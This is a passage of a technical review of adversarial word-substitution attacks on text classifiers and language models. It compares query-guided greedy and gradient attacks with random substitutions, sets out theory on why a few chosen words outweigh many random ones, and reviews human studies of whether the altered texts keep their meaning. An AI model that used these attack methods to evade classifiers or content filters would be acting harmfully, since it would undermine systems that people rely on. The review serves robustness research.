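Without constraints, repeated sampling flipped 98.7% of the sentences, almost as many as greedy search, and needed only 16 queries on average. It proposes substitutions at random, but it queries the classifier after every draw and discards the changes that don't help. The result therefore doesn't show that random substitutions work nearly as well as chosen ones.

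Suppose each random replacement raises or lowers the correct class's score by 0.05, with equal probability. Without feedback, ten replacements leave the score unchanged on average. With feedback, the attack discards the roughly five that raise the score and keeps the rest, which together lower it by about 0.25.

Berger and colleagues' simple heuristics draw each word without querying the target, but then use a query to decide whether to keep it. Their description of the heuristics as working without queries is therefore true only of the draw, and these success rates don't show how often unguided changes flip a decision.

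Random proposals also need many more changes. In a 20-word sentence, greedy search changed about two words, repeated sampling seven or eight, and the single pass of random draws about ten. Repeated sampling changes fewer words than the single pass because it can improve a replacement it has already made without adding to the count. This also makes it not strictly comparable with the other attacks, which may change each word only once.

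The differences shrink under the tight constraints. The word vectors cover 65,713 words, and a word has on average 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.9. Words that have any such neighbours have 2.63 on average, so nearly three quarters of the vocabulary has none. The other constraints reduce these numbers further. When an attack has only two or three options for a word, a random choice is often the best one, and when most words have no options, the order in which the attack tries them hardly matters.

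The figures support a weaker conclusion than Berger and colleagues' claim that the search space is so restricted that almost any choice will work. The gap between greedy search and the random trial falls from 51 points under relaxed constraints to 9 under tight ones, but greedy search still flips nearly twice as many sentences. Even greedy search fails on about four out of five sentences, so for most sentences no choice works. A small gap between chosen and random replacements can therefore mean that the attacker had little to choose from.

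### The same positions with different replacements

The most controlled test of replacement choice comes from work on language models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 Wikipedia passages. They changed the tokens at randomly chosen positions in two ways.

1. For each position, use the gradient to find the 50 tokens in the vocabulary that should raise the model's loss most.
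2. Test all 50 on the model and insert the one that raises the loss most. If none raises it, leave the original token in place.
3. For comparison, take the original passage again and put a completely random token at every position that the attack changed.

The two versions therefore have changes in the same places and differ only in the replacements. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. In the table for the smallest GPT-2, the figures in brackets express the loss as the typical probability that the model assigns to the next token. Output divergence compares the texts that the model generates from the original and altered passages, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

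| Tokens changed | Loss, random tokens | Loss, chosen tokens | Divergence, random | Divergence, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 (1 in 50) | 3.92 (1 in 50) | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 5% | 4.81 (1 in 120) | 5.38 (1 in 220) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Up to 30% | 8.52 (1 in 5,000) | 11.03 (1 in 62,000) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random ones at both rates. They raised it more in all six models, by 0.53 to 0.65 at the lower rate and by 1.19 to 2.51 at the higher one.

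Here, however, many random changes did more harm than a few chosen ones. Random tokens at 30% of positions raised the loss by 4.60, while chosen tokens at 5% raised it by 1.46. The classifier experiments showed the opposite pattern. The difference is partly due to how Chan and colleagues measure harm. Their formula scores every token of the altered passage, including the replacements. A random token in the middle of a sentence is itself very improbable, so each replacement raises the loss even if the model predicts the rest of the passage as well as before. A classifier's decision changes only when the score moves by more than the margin.

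The scoring of the replacements is only part of the reason, because the generated text also changed more after 30% random replacements (0.57) than after 5% chosen ones (0.25), and that measure doesn't count how improbable the new tokens are. But a continuation can differ in many words without any particular decision being wrong, so neither measure can be converted into a flip rate.

The gradient alone adds little to the attack's effect. Chan and colleagues let the attack change up to 30% of the tokens and varied how many candidates it tested at each position. GPT-2's loss was 8.52 with random tokens, 8.91 when the attack tested only the gradient's first suggestion, and 11.65 when it tested 100 candidates. An attack with one candidate probably leaves more of the original tokens in place, which lowers its loss, but most of the improvement still came from testing alternatives on the model. Each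 additional candidate raised the loss by an average of 0.22 between one and five candidates, but by only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

The kind of random replacement matters too. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the words with WordNet synonyms, without using the model to guide the choice. GPT-2's loss rose to 5.43, compared with 8.57 for random tokens at the same rate. Placing the most damaging tokens at 5% of the positions raised the loss to about the same level as the synonyms did, although those tokens did not have to be synonyms.

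## Why can a few chosen words outweigh many random ones?

Random replacements usually leave a decision unchanged because most of them miss the few words that matter, and those that do move the score partly cancel one another out. An attacker avoids both problems by replacing influential words and keeping only changes that push the score in the same direction. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Several theorems describe the same effect more generally, though none fits text exactly.

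### A review whose score is a sum

Suppose a classifier assigns each word a number and adds them up to score a review. It labels the review negative if the score is below zero and positive otherwise. A 100-word review contains five strong words that contribute +2 each, and the other 95 words contribute −5 in total, so the score is 10 − 5 = +5. Replacing a strong word with a neutral one lowers the score by 2. For simplicity, assume that replacing any other word doesn't change the score.

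An attacker who knows which words are strong can flip the decision by replacing three of them, which lowers the score to −1. Replacing two would leave the score at +1, so three is the minimum.

An experimenter who replaces m words at random flips the decision only if at least three of the five strong words are among them. The strong words can occupy C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 sets of positions, all equally likely relative to a random selection. In C(m, j) · C(100 − m, 5 − j) of these sets, exactly j strong words fall among the m replacements. The probability of a flip is therefore

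P = Σ C(m, j) · C(100 − m, 5 − j) / C(100, 5), summed over j = 3, 4 and 5

For ten replacements, the three terms are 480,600, 18,900 and 252. They add up to 499,752, or 0.7% of the total.

| Words replaced at random | Strong words among them, on average | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.006% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 16% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 70 | 3.5 | 84% |

Replacing three of the five strong words always flips the decision. Replacing 50 random words flips it exactly half the time, because the replaced half of the text is as likely as the other half to contain most of the strong words.

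The gap between chosen and random replacements depends on how much of the score comes from a few words. Suppose 50 words contributed +0.2 each instead of five contributing +2 each. The attacker would then need to replace 26 chosen words, while 51 random replacements would flip the decision half the time, so choosing would only halve the number of replacements. The gap also depends on the margin. If the five strong words contributed +2 each and the other words totaled −9, the score would be +1, and replacing one strong word would flip the decision. Ten random replacements would then flip it 42% of the time.

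### Random changes partly cancel

In a real text, many replacements would move the score slightly up or down. Suppose the score is again +5, but a random replacement for any word raises or lowers it by 0.5 with equal probability. An attacker who picks only replacements that lower the score needs 11 to flip the decision. An experimenter who replaces all 100 words at random flips it only 14% of the time, because most of the rises and falls cancel.

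If all changes are of equal size, k chosen changes have k times the effect of one, while m random changes typically have a net effect about √m times that of one. It therefore takes about k² random changes to match k chosen ones.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a geometric version of this. They consider a linear classifier, which computes f(x) = w · x + b from an input x of d numbers and decides by the sign of f. The smallest change that flips the decision moves x straight towards the boundary, along the weight vector w, and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For random noise, they take the greatest length at which no more than a share ε of all directions flips the decision. If ρ_adv and ρ_rand are the averages of these two lengths over all inputs, then for any ε below 1/12

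C₁ · √d · ρ_adv ≤ ρ_rand ≤ C₂ · √d · ρ_adv

with C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε). For ε = 1%, the constants are 0.31 and 1.07. With 10,000 input numbers, random noise must therefore be between 31 and 107 times as large as the smallest sufficient change.

The square root appears because only movement along w changes the score. A random direction of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1, so the square of its component along w is 1/d on average, and the component is typically about 1/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as a step straight along w to change the score by the same amount.

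Fawzi and colleagues also measured the gap on images of handwritten digits. On average, a chosen change of length 0.08 flipped the decision of a linear classifier that told fours from fives, while random noise had to reach a length of 0.97, about 12 times as much. For images with 784 pixels, like these, the theorem allows a factor between about 9 and 30.

### Curved boundaries and limited choice

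Neural networks have curved decision boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the factor of order √d still holds if the boundary curves gently enough. They measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying on one side of it, so a small ball means a sharp bend. The ball's radius must exceed the input's distance from the boundary by a factor that grows with d, everywhere on the boundary. This condition is demanding, but they report that their formula gave accurate estimates for the image networks they tested.

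The same paper also covers an attacker who can combine only m random directions but picks the best combination, which lowers the factor to about √(d/m). With d = 10,000, a change along a single random direction must be about 100 times the minimum length, while the best combination of 100 random directions needs only about 10 times the minimum. A similar effect may help explain why an attacker limited to a few synonyms per word can still do so much better than chance.

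These theorems concern continuous vectors and apply to words only by analogy. Noise can have any size and usually changes every coordinate, whereas replacing a word changes only that word's vector, and only to one of a limited number of values. It is also unclear what d would be for a text. A 100-word text with 300 numbers per word gives d = 30,000 and a factor of about 173, but counting each word as one dimension gives a factor of 10. Neither factor is an estimate of how many more random replacements than chosen ones a flip would take.

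A closer analogue is noise that falls mostly on a few coordinates. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, measure the size of such noise by adding up the absolute changes to all coordinates. For a linear classifier, the ratio of random to worst-case noise is then of the order of

d · max|w_i| / ‖w‖

where max|w_i| is the largest single weight. If all 100 weights are equal, the ratio is about 10. If one coordinate has all the weight, it is 100. Five equal weights and 95 zeros, as in the invented review, give about 45. As in the review, choosing pays most when a few inputs carry the decision. The formula leaves out constants that depend on ε, so it gives only a rough scale.

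### How many changes reach an error

Another line of theory uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. In many collections of long random texts, almost every text is a short Hamming distance from any group of them that isn't very small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Suppose each text has 100 positions, each containing "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and a classifier makes an error whenever a text has at most 43 "yes", which happens in about 10% of texts. More than half of all texts have 50 or fewer "yes", so changing at most seven words is enough to turn any of those into an error. If texts have 10,000 positions and the classifier makes an error at 4,936 "yes" or fewer, it again fails on about 10% of texts, and at most 64 changes are enough for half of all texts. The share of the text that has to change falls from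 7% to 0.6% because the typical distance from the average number of "yes" grows only with the square root of the text's length.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use this effect to limit how robust any classifier can be. If the n positions are independent and the classifier makes errors on a share ε of texts, then the share of texts within b changes of an error is at least

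1 − e^(−b²/n) / ε

If ε is 10%, at least half of all 100-word texts are within 18 changes of an error. For texts of 10,000 words, 174 changes are enough. The formula holds for any classifier, whichever texts it gets wrong.

If an experimenter replaces the words at some positions with new draws from the original distribution, the result is another random text, and the classifier still misclassifies 10% of such texts. Random changes can therefore turn at most one in nine correctly classified texts into errors, however many positions change. Under the same assumptions, a well-chosen set of changes can cause an error on most texts.

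The assumptions fit text poorly because the words of a real text depend on one another, which can destroy the effect. In an extreme case, if every review were either "good" or "bad" repeated 100 times, turning one kind into the other would take 100 changes. The effect doesn't strictly require independence, since it also occurs among random orderings of a list, but we can't simply assume that it occurs in English. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether it occurs even in images.

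Under the theorem, an attacker can also use any word that can occur at a position, not just synonyms, so the altered text may not mean the same as the original. An error means the classifier is wrong about the altered text's correct class, which may differ from the original text's class.

For real classifiers, the formula overstates how many changes an attack needs. BERT made errors on 3% of Yelp reviews, which average 152 words. If the words were independent, the formula would guarantee an error within 26 changes for half the reviews. Greedy search changed fewer than four words on average in the reviews it flipped, even though it could only substitute approximate synonyms. The formula gives a higher number because its guarantee covers every possible classifier, including ones far more robust than BERT.

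The formula proves that a nearby error exists but gives no way to find it. For independent positions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides attacks that find one in polynomial time, even when the initial error rate is small, as long as that rate doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n.

### Do real classifiers add up words?

If classifiers worked like the invented sum, deleting unimportant words would not change the decision, and a word would have the same effect whatever the rest of the text contained. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

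In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested how many words they could remove from a text without changing the model's prediction. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, stopping when any further deletion would change the prediction. It uses beam search to look for the shortest possible remainder. On SNLI, it shortened hypotheses from about eight words to 1.5 on average. In one example, it reduced a hypothesis about two men dancing in the street to "dancing". The model still classified it as a contradiction of the premise, although its confidence fell from 98% to 71%.

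People could not make the same judgements. On pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, their accuracy fell from 76% with the full hypothesis to 28% with the reduced one. People shown a reduced hypothesis beside one with randomly deleted words preferred each about equally often. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis.

These results fit a classifier that relies on one or two words, but they don't mean that random deletions are harmless. Input reduction queries the model at every step, as an attack does, but it removes only words whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged.

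Input reduction also provides evidence that models don't simply add up the contributions of individual words. In a question-answering example about a contest for free advertising, "advertisement" was the most important word in the question, but it became the least important after the search deleted another word. In a simple sum, removing one word would not change what another contributes. Feng and colleagues warn that a map of word importance can be misleading because it suggests a weighted sum of words, even when the model combines them in other ways.

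### Reliance on cue words

Some words strongly affect a classifier's decision because they are useful shortcuts in the training data. Feng and colleagues point to earlier work on SNLI, which found patterns in the hypotheses that let a model learn the task without seeing the premises. The model may then treat a word such as "dancing" as evidence of a contradiction even when the premise also mentions dancing. "Linux" probably affects AG News classifiers so strongly for a similar reason, since the word reliably indicates a technology story in ordinary news.

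Cues like these can give excellent accuracy but little robustness. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this in their 2015 paper with tiny images of either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness of all the pixels classifies every image correctly, but in a version with four pixels, a change of length 0.1 flips its decision. A classifier that responds to the direction of the line is just as accurate, but flipping its decision takes a change of length 0.71.

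Feng and colleagues instead attribute their short remainders mainly to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach models to give uncertain answers to meaningless input. After they trained the models to give uncertain answers to reduced texts, the average remainder on SNLI grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal texts. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can be overconfident about a cue.

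Different models often share such cues. When Feng and colleagues gave the reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

### When picking the best word each time works

If the effects of word substitutions simply add up, an attacker can easily find the best combination by choosing the words with the largest individual effects. Lei and colleagues compared one attack that assumes effects add up with two that don't, using the same replacements on a convolutional network. The simplest attack uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement and adds up the estimates. Greedy search tests replacements on the model one word at a time. The third attack uses gradients to pick five influential words, then tests combinations of their replacements. The table shows each attack's success rate when it could change up to 20% of the words.

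| Test set | Sum of gradient estimates | Greedy search | Combinations of up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam email | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The poor result for the summed estimates suggests that the network is far from linear over the distance between a word and its substitute. The advantage of testing combinations suggests that words also interact, but part of that advantage comes from noise in the network. The network switched off a random 5% of its units even while classifying, which could hide the effect of a single replacement. Changing five words at once has a larger effect, which stands out from the noise.

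If word changes have diminishing returns (submodularity), greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible result, even when their effects don't add exactly. Suppose the best m changes would raise the wrong class's score by G. With diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/m or more of the remaining gap to G, and greedy search always takes the change that closes the most. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of G, which is less than 1/e of G. With three changes, it is at most 8/27 of G, so greedy search achieves at least 70% of the possible rise.

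Lei and colleagues' proof of diminishing returns for a convolutional network rests on four conditions:

- the windows of words that the network examines don't overlap
- the weights in the last layer are not negative
- the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower the output of any of the network's filters
- the network has no dropout, meaning no random switching off of units, and doesn't convert its scores into probabilities

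Returns diminish in such a network because each filter passes on only its highest value in the whole text. Suppose that value is 1, and one replacement would create a 3 in one window and another a 2 elsewhere. Alone, the first would raise the maximum by 2 and the second by 1, but together they would raise it by only 2. For a recurrent network that keeps its running summary as a single number, the proof requires positive weights and an activation function that rises more slowly as its input grows.

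Real classifiers break these conditions, and converting scores into probabilities is enough to break diminishing returns even for a plain sum. In the invented 100-word review, replacing strong words lowers the score from 5 to 3, 1 and −1. The usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of 0.7%, 4.7%, 26.9% and 73.1% for the negative class. Each replacement raises the probability by more than the one before, yet greedy search still finds the minimum of three words. Diminishing returns are thus sufficient but not necessary for greedy search to do well, so its good results against BERT don't establish that BERT has this property.

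### How many places can flip a label

Chosen words would have no advantage over random ones against a classifier that changed its decision after every edit. The standard example is parity, which depends on whether a text contains an even or an odd number of some symbol. Adding or removing one copy of that symbol anywhere changes the answer, so a random position works as well as a chosen one. A function's sensitivity is the number of positions at which a single change flips its answer. For a string of n symbols, parity has a sensitivity of n, the highest possible. Random changes can fail where chosen ones succeed only if the sensitivity is low but not zero.

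Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted this idea to language. They divide a text x into separate groups of words P₁, …, P_k, let a language model propose new words for one group at a time, and measure how much the output f varies on a scale from −1 to 1. The block sensitivity is the largest total that any division gives:

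bs(f, x) = max Σ Var(f(X) | X matches x outside P_i)

A third reason plausible random replacements often fail to flip the decision is that the rest of the sentence makes words of the same sentiment more likely. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the neighbouring adjectives made negative words unlikely. All ten substitutes that the language model proposed for "gorgeous" kept the review positive, so the variance was zero. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the proposals for "funny" included "bleak", and the variance was 0.58.

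In the sentence about the "gorgeous" movie, Hahn and colleagues found only one group of words whose replacement changed the label, and the block sensitivity was 0.93. The "painfully funny" sentence had three separate groups and a block sensitivity of 1.88. Reviews that mix positive and negative phrases generally had higher values.

Across 15 tasks, simple classification of sentiment, opinion and similar properties had low sensitivity, with most texts scoring below 3. Tasks that require reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another, had the highest average sensitivity. In one example from such a task, replacing any one of five separate groups of words could change the answer. This difference may help explain why TextFooler with random positions flipped more decisions on SNLI than on film reviews.

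For the simple tasks, sensitivity rose with length only in very short sentences and then levelled off. A longer text therefore has few more places where a change flips the label, so a random change is less likely to hit one.

These measurements mostly describe the task, since a substitute such as "bleak" can change the correct label along with the prediction. When people rather than the model labelled the altered texts, the sensitivities correlated closely with the original ones, at 0.85 for film reviews. Low sensitivity shows that only a few parts of a text determine its class, but it doesn't explain why replacing one of those parts with a synonym flips a classifier's decision.

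Hahn and colleagues also proved a limit on block sensitivity for classifiers that average over a text. If a model averages features from groups of k neighbouring words, each feature has length at most C, and the final step magnifies differences by at most L, then the block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k², however long the text is. For a model that averages single word vectors, with L and C both equal to 1, the limit is 2.

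LSTMs have no such limit, since they can represent parity exactly, but they rarely learn functions like it. When Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial functions, the networks learned the low-sensitivity functions perfectly but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones, even after 100,000 training steps.

### What changes with transformers

BERT and current language models share a design called the transformer. Earlier theory suggested that one symbol's influence on a transformer must shrink as the text gets longer. If so, a single word could hardly decide the class of a long text.

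*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains why this doesn't hold in practice. The older bounds apply to transformers without layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. They imply that transformers should struggle even with a rule that depends only on the first symbol of a string, yet transformers learn it well. This rule is the extreme case of a few words outweighing many. In a string of 1,000 symbols, changing the first one always flips the answer, while changing a random one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

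Transformers have more trouble learning highly sensitive functions such as parity, which they can represent only with very precise parameter settings. The paper proves that on long inputs, tiny changes to those settings tend to produce a function with much lower sensitivity. Training is therefore unlikely to find them and favours functions that depend on few positions. Random substitutions are unlikely to flip the decision of such a classifier, but an attacker can target the few words it depends on.

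*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives another bound, which limits how far the output of a one-layer transformer can move when the way a text is split into tokens changes by at most k edits. The bound depends on k and on the size of the model's weights. It covers the worst case, so it also holds for random edits, but it doesn't show how much smaller their effect would be than that of chosen ones.

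In language models, too, most substitutions appear to have some effect. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses substitutions by the distance between token vectors. Some tokens, including certain punctuation marks, have vectors so close together that exchanging them barely affects the output, but only a small fraction of all substitutions are this harmless. The analysis is explicitly heuristic and covers only the model's first layer. It suggests that many random substitutions change the scores but fail to flip a decision because their effects are too small or cancel out.

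Chan and colleagues found that the choice of token affects the model's internal representations as well as its final output. In GPT-2, chosen tokens altered these representations more than random tokens at the same positions did.

### The length of the word vectors

If the square-root theorem applied directly to text, word vectors with more dimensions should widen the gap between chosen and random changes. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, looked for a link between the number of dimensions and adversarial attacks. They start from the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. By analogy, many texts might lie so close to a decision boundary that a small change is enough to cross it. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't establish a cause.

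In the experiments, altered texts worked well only against models whose word vectors had the same length as those of the model under attack. Longer vectors did not simply make attacks easier, although earlier work had reported that they did for images. The result is hard to attribute to length alone, because models with vectors of different lengths also have different vectors for every word. A substitution that exploits the exact position of one vector may fail against any separately trained model.

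Other evidence suggests that some substitutions depend much less on the particular model. The dictionary that Enhos and colleagues prepared on a similar classifier needed only slightly more queries than one prepared on the target. Attacks probably exploit both weaknesses that models share and weaknesses specific to one model. Cue words come from the training data, so models trained on similar data tend to share them, but the synonym that lowers the score most can differ from one model to the next.

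## Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Altered texts often don't keep their meaning, though this depends on the attack and on what counts as "the same". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people, who gave the correct label to 72% of altered reviews and 89% of unaltered ones. People still give most of TextFooler's altered reviews the original label, but far fewer of its substitutions preserve the exact meaning. When the attack must meet stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar, its success rate against BERT falls from at least 85% to between 5% and 15%.

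A flip is an error only if the text's correct class has stayed the same. Most experiments assume it has when the altered text scores as similar enough to the original. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which tests misinformation classifiers, gives the practical reason for this assumption, which is that people would otherwise have to label every altered text again.

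### Four standards

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses a line of Shakespeare to distinguish the requirements for an altered text. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical but clear. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has changed it. The paper also lists closeness in spelling, which matters mainly for attacks that misspell words. For a classifier, the essential requirement is that a person would still give the text the same label.

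A substitution that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", for example, may do so in a task that separates modern from Early Modern English. Conversely, changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" in a complaint about a restaurant alters the facts, but the review is still negative.

One TextFooler attack on BERT counts as a success in the experiment even though the altered text fails several standards. The original review says the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changes from positive to negative, and a person might well agree with the new label.

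### TextFooler's own evaluation

Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 altered sentences from MR, made to fool an LSTM, and 100 from SNLI, made to fool BERT. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated the meaning of each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings on a five-point scale fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

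These are good results, but the samples are small. With 100 sentences, an observed agreement of 92% is compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 96%. People also disagree about unaltered reviews, so not every mismatch means that a substitution changed the label.

The paper describes several failures too. In a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man, "shows" becomes "testify". In another, a man who is "biking" becomes a man who is "motorcycle". A substitution can also change the right answer in SNLI without sounding odd. If the first sentence says that a kid is running, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

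### A clearer question and stricter rules

Morris and colleagues suspected that people give overly high ratings when asked whether two texts are "similar", because passages that differ by a few words look similar even when their meanings differ. So they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

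LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as wrong verb forms after words like "can't", which rose from 25 to 328 across 3,115 texts. When judges saw a mixture of real and altered MR sentences, they correctly identified which kind each was 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

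The researchers then built TFAdjusted, which searches like TextFooler but under stricter rules. It requires a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, thresholds based on human ratings, and it rejects changes in which LanguageTool finds new errors. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Test set | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
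|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in success rate comes from the word similarity rule. Without that rule, the rate returns to between 53% and 87%, while dropping the grammar check adds less than two percentage points. Berger and colleagues found that most words have no neighbour with a similarity of 0.9, so the success rates are low partly because TFAdjusted has few words to try. This makes them weaker evidence that BERT would handle every good synonym correctly.

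### How many replacements are synonyms?

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet to check 26,600 substitutions that PWWS had made in 4,140 AG News items. Only about 20% were synonyms for the word's sense in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms for some other sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under a wrong one, and PWWS doesn't distinguish between them.

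Other sources of replacements did worse. For each word, the 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors included an average of 0.22 synonyms that matched the word's sense. The average for BERT was 0.08 when the original word was masked and 0.14 when it was visible.

These counts probably make the replacements look worse than they are. WordNet lists few synonyms for many words, so an acceptable substitute may be missing from it. A program also chose the sense of each original word, and such programs make mistakes. Nobody asked readers about the many candidates outside WordNet's lists, although Chiang and Lee's examples suggest that most are unrelated words.

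They also tested whether the usual constraints catch the bad candidates. A threshold on word similarity removed antonyms well but separated right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms only a little better than chance. The sentence encoder was even less useful, scoring sentences with antonyms about as high as sentences with synonyms. Replacing words with random common ones still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. Many attacks accept anything above about 0.85, and some accept less.

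### Is BERT robust after all?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether single substitutions from four attacks on AG News and Yelp preserved the meaning. The workers saw 100 substitutions per attack, each with a few words of context, and rated their agreement from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

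| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly below 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

The last column comes from a calculation. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

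Σ p(i) · qⁱ

If each word change has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 24%), an attack that changes two words has about a 6% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. The paper concludes that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve the meaning.

The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high, since a reader is less likely to accept several changes together than one alone. But good substitutions may cluster, which would make it too low. A text whose words have close synonyms could receive three good replacements while another receives three bad ones. If every attack changed the same number of words and each text had only good or only bad replacements, the share of valid TextFooler attacks would be 24% instead of 4%. The ratings don't show how strong this clustering is.

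The workers' answers also depended on the wording of the task. In a first trial, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then clarified the instructions and added test questions to detect careless answers.

Hauser and colleagues' experiments with TextFooler's settings don't depend on the formula. When they made the sentence check compare every version with the original instead of the previous version, at the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum word similarity to 0.8 and the sentence similarity to 0.90 reduced the rate to 7.5% and 11.1%, respectively. Much of TextFooler's success therefore depends on loose similarity rules, though BERT still misclassifies some texts under the tighter ones.

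### What readers notice

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers more attacks and measures several standards separately. They ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library on DistilBERT, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants saw original and altered reviews in random order, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw some altered reviews beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table shows seven of the nine attacks. FGA is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack.

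| Attack | People chose the correct label | People suspected a computer | Meaning rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original review) | 88.8% | 21.4% | not rated |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

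People usually still give reviews altered by TextFooler their original label, but the reviews often look suspicious. Reviews altered by BAE look less suspicious than those from any other attack except FGA, yet people label them correctly only slightly more often than chance. BAE's language model can insert a word that reads naturally but reverses the review's opinion.

Across all nine attacks, participants suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews. When they suspected one, they identified 45% of the changed words. They identified 52% when they were told how many words had changed.

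The paper reports that people misclassified 28% of the altered reviews. They also misclassified 11% of the originals, so the changes account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. People found reviews more suspicious when more words had been changed, so sampling evenly across perturbation rates of up to 40% may exaggerate how suspicious a typical attack looks. Their accuracy did not depend on the number of changed words.

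Of the TextFooler reviews, 86% had a correct label, while Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid. These figures are compatible because they come from different texts and apply different standards. A review can contain several imprecise synonyms and still be clearly favourable. The label is therefore the better test of whether a sentiment classifier made a mistake, while the stricter standard is more suitable for an attacker who needs to deliver an exact message.

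### Do strict filters leave real errors?

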